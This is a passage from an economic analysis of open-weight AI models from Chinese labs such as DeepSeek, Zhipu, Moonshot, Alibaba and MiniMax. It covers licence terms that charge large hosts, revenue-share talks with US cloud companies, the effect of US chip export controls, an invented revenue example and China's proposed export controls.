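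Epoch AI also estimates that only about 8 per cent of customers' spending on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. That seems inconsistent with Liang's claim that outside hosts cannot make money from them. DeepSeek might never have won all of the remaining business, since some buyers avoid Chinese APIs, but the hosts are clearly earning something. An investor says in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* that Fireworks AI, a Californian host that runs Chinese open models for large companies, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. That would put its revenue level with Moonshot's.

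On 20 October, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its own models at scale. If DeepInfer makes hosting cheaper for others, *k* falls, and so does the highest price DeepSeek can safely charge.

### Free weights and a paid API

DeepSeek and Zhipu have both charged higher API prices for models released under the MIT licence. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of 70 to 80 per cent on the V4 models' API.

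Zhipu's accounts show how quickly a lab's main source of revenue can change. In 2025 it earned 534 million yuan, or 73.7 per cent of its revenue, by installing models on the computers of customers such as state-owned companies and banks. Its cloud API brought in only 190 million that year, but 825 million in the first half of 2026, or 86.5 per cent of revenue. Zhipu raised API prices by 83 per cent in the first quarter, yet the number of calls grew by 400 per cent. Its managers concluded that a good enough model gives a lab pricing power.

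That conclusion may be too strong. Zhipu launched the closed GLM-5-Turbo at around the same time, and demand for AI coding was growing everywhere. Zhipu's API business is also less profitable per yuan of sales, with a gross margin of 24.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with about 48.8 per cent for installations in 2025. Zhipu moved away from installations because each one needs its own delivery and maintenance, so costs rise with sales. An API can grow much faster, but open weights expose it to the kind of competition GLM-5.3-Flash faced on OpenRouter.

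### Licences that charge large hosts

In July 2026, Goldman Sachs suggested another source of income, which it called "paid weights", where labs would charge cloud platforms for hosting their models but leave the weights free to download. The Next Web's *China’s free AI models may not stay free, Goldman says* points out that developers could keep using the last free version or switch to a lab that did not charge.

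Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 makes such charges possible. It applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, which sell other companies inference or fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). If such a business and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, it "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 commercially. This threshold counts revenue from all products, so a cloud company with billions in sales needs an agreement before selling any access to K3. A start-up whose only revenue is $19 million from hosting K3 owes Moonshot nothing.

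The licence exempts internal use, products with K3 built in, and anyone who uses K3 through one of Moonshot's certified partners. A very large product built on K3 must otherwise display the model's name, which partly addresses the problem of companies using Kimi without their customers knowing.

Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max sets a higher threshold, $50 million, but covers more kinds of business. It applies to hosts and to "AI Work Assistants", meaning coding and office products like Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork, so it protects Alibaba's applications as well as its cloud. Translation and shopping tools can still use the model for free. Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. Many hosts can run a model of that size, so Alibaba could not have charged much for it, and developers who build on it may later pay for Qwen3.8-Max.

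MiniMax relaxed its licence terms between M2.7 and M3. The April licence for M2.7 banned all commercial use without written permission. The June licence for M3 required permission only for products or services with more than $20 million in annual revenue. Providers of smaller ones had to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify MiniMax once. Some developers thanked MiniMax for listening, though others still found the definition of commercial use vague.

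| Model (2026) | Who needs the lab's permission for commercial use |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nobody (MIT) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Nobody (MIT) |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts in groups with annual revenue above $10 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts in groups with annual revenue above $20 million |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosts and makers of work assistants in groups with annual revenue above $50 million |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Hosts and makers of work assistants of any size |
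| MiniMax M2.7 | All commercial users |
| MiniMax M3 | Products or services with annual revenue above $20 million |

Some licence restrictions are not meant to earn money. The $10 billion threshold for GLM-5.3, Zhipu's flagship, requires the largest clouds to pass a security review rather than pay a fee. MiniMax's licence for its H3 video model excludes the US, the EU, Britain and South Korea. The company attributes the US exclusion to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and the EU and British exclusions to changing regulation.

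MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp had already adopted similar licences because cloud companies were selling their free software as a service. A lab might not be able to enforce such terms, because courts have not yet settled whether copyright protects model weights. The thresholds also affect very few companies in China, for now mainly the big cloud companies, because even SiliconFlow, the largest independent host there, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025.

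### A share of the hosts' revenue

Some hosts have already signed agreements. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, announced in July that it would share revenue from Kimi tokens with Moonshot, but did not give the percentage. DigitalOcean's chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, confirmed to Reuters that his company had a commercial agreement with Moonshot. He did not disclose the price, but said the paid partnership included help with running the model efficiently and early access to the next one. Those benefits give a host a reason to pay even if it doubts that a court would enforce the licence.

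Moonshot then asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the three largest US cloud providers, for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3, according to a late-August Reuters report recounted in The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*. If the three sold $1 billion of K3 services a year, a 30 per cent share would bring Moonshot $300 million.

For a lab with thin margins, taking a share of a host's revenue could be better than selling the tokens itself. Zhipu keeps about 25 cents of each dollar of API sales after the cost of serving them, whereas a 30 per cent share would give Moonshot 30 cents of each dollar the host earns, and Moonshot would not have to supply any chips. DeepSeek, with its estimated margin of 70 to 80 per cent, would earn less per token from such a share than from its own API. A revenue share also raises the limit on what Moonshot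 can charge for its own API before a host undercuts it, because a host that has costs of *kc* and gives up 30 per cent of its revenue must charge at least *kc*/0.7, or about 1.43*kc*, to break even.

Moonshot and the US cloud companies had not agreed on how to divide the revenue, what data Moonshot could see, or how it could check the number of tokens sold, according to Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026). Large customers often buy many services in one discounted contract, which makes it hard to work out how much of the revenue came from K3. The cloud companies also have to keep any audit from exposing their customers' data. During the talks, the US government was threatening to blacklist Moonshot.

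No outcome had become public by early December 2026. By then Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro, and the clouds could host DeepSeek's V4 Pro without paying anyone. Moonshot opened by demanding thirty per cent when K3 was the strongest open model, and it will find that harder to get as free alternatives catch up.

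## How do chip shortages and export controls change the choice?

A lab that takes a share of revenue from the companies that host its models earns money from requests it lacks the chips to serve itself. This matters a great deal to Chinese labs, because US export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022.

### US controls and the supply of chips

The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Since November 2023, suppliers have also needed a licence to send such chips to a Chinese company's offices or data centres outside China, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, then let exports resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump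 Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US received 25 per cent of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau, which runs US export controls, began to judge each licence application separately instead of presuming it would refuse. Nvidia still cannot sell its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips to China.

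Between December 2025 and May 2026 the bureau approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had sought. Tencent's licences covered 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000 and Baidu's 43,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Far fewer arrived, at least at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a senior Commerce Department official told Congress in July of only "minimal exports" of H200s. One industry analyst blamed Beijing's slowness in authorising imports. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200s and related chips in China, but said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s there.

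Chinese companies also got restricted chips through other countries. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. Many servers also contain no AI chips. But servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost.

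Renting chips abroad was another way around the controls, and the US restricted it in November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence for any data centre worldwide that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the threshold is 12 million units of a standard measure of processing performance. An H200 chip rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the US.

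It is much less clear how many chips any one lab has. According to Huxiu's summary of a leaked transcript, Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the US leaders had. Huxiu's shorter description of the same page gives 20,000 as the total for China, but that cannot be right if the estimate by Nanos and colleagues is even roughly correct. Liang saw the chip shortage as the main difference between Chinese and US labs. He thought it also explained the talent gap, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. DeepSeek has probably added a good deal of computing power since, given how much money it has raised and spent.

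### Letting others meet the demand

Labs use much the same chips to train models as to run them, so a lab that is short of chips has to turn customers away or slow down its research. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve the extra customers on their own chips.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, at first only on its own platform. Within three days it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It released the weights on 27 July, about a week after the pause. Companies with enough chips could then run K3 for customers Moonshot could not serve.

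The newsletter Interconnected points out that Moonshot had promised the weights at launch, so the pause did not cause the release. But Moonshot may well have expected the shortage. Interconnected says Moonshot "almost surely needs other providers to meet demand". Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that releasing the weights lets a lab use computing capacity that other companies have already built. He thinks limited computing power makes openness more attractive to Chinese labs but does not fully explain it.

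Hosts in the US can also buy chips that Moonshot cannot. The November rule may make this more important, because it restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies, but a US host that runs downloaded weights for US customers is working for itself. If the host's contract pays Moonshot a share of the revenue, the distinction is less clear, because the rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, directly or indirectly. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a different prediction, that Chinese labs may train at home and run their models abroad. They could do that with closed models too, as long as each data centre stayed below the limit or had a licence.

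### An invented example

Suppose customers want 30 units of a model's output at a price of 1 per unit, and the lab has enough chips to supply 10. If the model is closed, the lab earns 10 and the other 20 units of demand go unmet. If the lab publishes the weights and charges no fee, other companies can host the model and supply the 20, but the lab still earns only 10. If those hosts pay the lab 30 per cent of their sales, it earns another 6, for a total of 16.

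This assumes that the lab keeps every customer it can serve. But Zhipu's daily volume for GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter fell by 70 per cent after it published the weights, which suggests that some customers leave. The last two rows of the table assume the same loss.

| Lab's income (invented figures) | Chips for 10 units | Chips for all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 10 | 30 |
| Open, no fee, lab keeps its customers | 10 | 30 |
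| Open, 30% share, lab keeps its customers | 16 | 30 |
| Open, no fee, hosts take 70% of lab's sales | 3 | 9 |
| Open, 30% share, hosts take 70% of lab's sales | 11.1 | 15.3 |

With chips for 10 units and a 30 per cent share, the lab earns more by opening the model unless hosts take more than about 8.6 of the 10 units it would otherwise sell itself. Without a fee, it earns nothing directly from hosts and loses money as soon as one customer leaves. DeepSeek, which does not charge hosts, would therefore need some other benefit from openness, such as the staff morale that Liang describes.

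If the lab has enough chips to supply all 30 units, there is no unmet demand for hosts to serve, so opening the model could raise the lab's income only by attracting enough new customers. If hosts took 70 per cent of the lab's sales, they would have to sell 70 units instead of 21 to bring the lab's income back to 30. By comparison, total use of GLM-5.3-Flash grew by only 17 per cent.

The better option can change when the comparison is by profit. A lab with a 25 per cent gross margin, close to Zhipu's, earns a profit of 7.5 by selling all 30 units itself. In the bottom row it would earn about 8.6, because it keeps 25 per cent of its own sales but receives 30 per cent of the hosts'. It gains this much only if it can use the freed chips for other work, such as training, since chips it already owns cost nearly as much when they are idle.

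### Why scarcity can favour closed models

The example keeps the price at 1, but a closed lab with three times as many orders as it can fill would normally charge more. At 1.6 per unit, it would earn 16 from its 10 units, as much as the open lab earns with a 30 per cent share and no lost customers. Liang believes doubling DeepSeek's prices would hardly reduce use, and Zhipu's API use kept growing after its steep price rise in early 2026. If customers in the example were as willing to pay, the closed lab could charge 2, sell all 10 units and earn 20. An open lab could not charge 2 while hosts offered the same model for 1.

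A chip shortage therefore gives a lab reasons both to open its model and to keep it closed. Hosts would value the customers the lab can't serve, so it can release the weights and try to collect a fee from hosts. But the same excess demand lets the lab charge high prices for the limited service it can provide, as long as nobody else can sell access to the model. High prices also bring in money for training sooner than a revenue share that requires lengthy negotiations with each host. However, most of the customers the lab turns away will probably use a competitor's model, and some may not come back.

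Open weights also help whoever has the most chips. If DeepSeek publishes a model under the MIT licence, Alibaba and Tencent can sell it to Chinese companies at a scale DeepSeek cannot match. Labs with more chips can also train the model further. A small lab may accept this while it is little known and needs developers to try its models, but it has more to lose once its model is good enough to attract large customers.

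### Do labs with fewer chips release more?

If unmet demand were the main reason for openness, companies with plenty of chips should release fewer open models. ByteDance fits this prediction, since it can afford far more chips than Moonshot or DeepSeek and is more closed than either. But ByteDance also has to serve Doubao's huge user base, so it may still be short of chips. The comparison depends on how many chips each company has relative to demand for its models, and companies rarely publish either figure. ByteDance's consumer apps also make it less reliant on outside developers, which would explain its choice just as well.

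The other large companies fit this explanation less well. Tencent had licences for twice as many US chips as Alibaba, yet one of Tencent's open models was among the five most used on OpenRouter in July. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August but withheld those of Qwen4-Max three months later. A sudden easing of its chip supply probably did not cause the change, particularly since the US issued its remote-access rule on 16 November, the day Qwen4-Max appeared. The rule, which took effect three days later, also came too late to have influenced that decision much. As a cloud company, Alibaba has less reason than Moonshot to send unmet demand to other clouds, and it can decide model by model whether to release the weights.

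Moonshot's history fits poorly with the scarcity argument. According to Interconnected, its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Moonshot therefore opened its models when it had too few customers, and demand outgrew its chip supply only later. That shortage may explain why Moonshot began charging hosts better than it explains why the company publishes weights at all.

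DeepSeek's behaviour over the next year or two will be a better test of whether chip scarcity drives its open releases. It has published its weights throughout a chip shortage, and it now has the money to buy many more chips. If it keeps publishing them once it can serve most of its customers itself, scarcity was probably never its main reason for doing so. The result could still be hard to interpret, because DeepSeek might withhold a model for safety reasons under the conditions it announced in December for releasing its strongest models.

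### Chinese chips

Chinese labs can also reduce their dependence on Nvidia by using chips made in China, mainly by Huawei. But developers have written most AI software for Nvidia's chips, so engineers have to rewrite and test the parts that control the hardware before a model runs well on another company's chips.

DeepSeek is helping build a compiler for TileLang, a language for writing these programs at a higher level, so engineers have less to rewrite for each kind of chip. According to Huxiu's summary, Liang said this would greatly reduce the cost of adapting models to Chinese chips. He expected Chinese chips to lose their reputation for poor software within a year, leaving production capacity as the only real bottleneck. The summary also mentions 16,000 Huawei 950 cards in connection with DeepSeek, but it is unclear whether Liang counted them in his total of 20,000 H-series equivalents.

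Open weights let a chipmaker adapt a popular model without waiting for the lab, and any Chinese cloud provider that owns the chips can then offer the model. Every new model that runs well on Huawei's chips gives customers another reason to buy them, and the engineers who adapted it can reuse some of the work for the next one. A closed lab can still adapt its models for its own Huawei machines, but other companies cannot build on the result unless the lab publishes the software.

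A lab that publishes its models benefits indirectly. Better software for Huawei chips helps every Chinese lab, including those that keep their models closed, and more demand could make the chips harder to get while production is limited. A lab could gain more if Huawei gave it early access or a larger allocation in return.

### Blacklisting and export licences

In July 2026, around K3's release, US officials threatened to blacklist Moonshot. The harm from a blacklisting would depend on the licence. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, argues that courts might not let the government stop a US company from using weights it has downloaded, because the download could count as a legally exempt transfer of information. But K3's licence requires large hosts to have a contract with Moonshot before they sell the model. Interconnected explains that this contract would clearly be illegal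 if the US put Moonshot on a sanctions list that bars Americans from doing business with it. The Commerce Department can also block "transactions" with companies from countries it considers adversaries, and a contract fits that term much more clearly than a download does.

The threat of sanctions therefore makes a revenue share less valuable. In the example, if every host had to stop paying, the lab's income would fall from 16 to 10. The hosts would also lose their right to sell the model, whereas they could probably keep selling it if the weights were under the MIT licence. A closed API would not protect the lab either, since sanctions could stop US customers from paying for it. Sanctions would make it hard for a lab to earn money in the US whatever it did, but they would interfere least with free weights.

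China's government has also proposed export controls. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export they would ban or restrict. The bans would cover items such as the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

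AsiaOne reported in October that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. For a model on the list, a lab could therefore sell API access to foreigners without an export licence but might need one to publish the weights, which favours keeping them closed. The draft reduces this difference by exempting technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and by promising simpler licensing for open-source exports.

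The exemption for public technology protects models that labs have already released, but it gives less protection to new models, which are not public until the lab publishes them. According to ChinaTalk, companies must also register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. A lab with a model close to the restricted categories may therefore have to wait for officials before publishing, and each week of delay makes the release less useful for attracting developers. Most general-purpose models may fall outside the list, and the commerce ministry has said most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

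Labs have kept publishing weights since the draft appeared. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was available to download by 22 October, and Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro about two weeks later. The capabilities that attract customers could still cause trouble for later models, because a model that is very good at programming is probably also good at finding software vulnerabilities.
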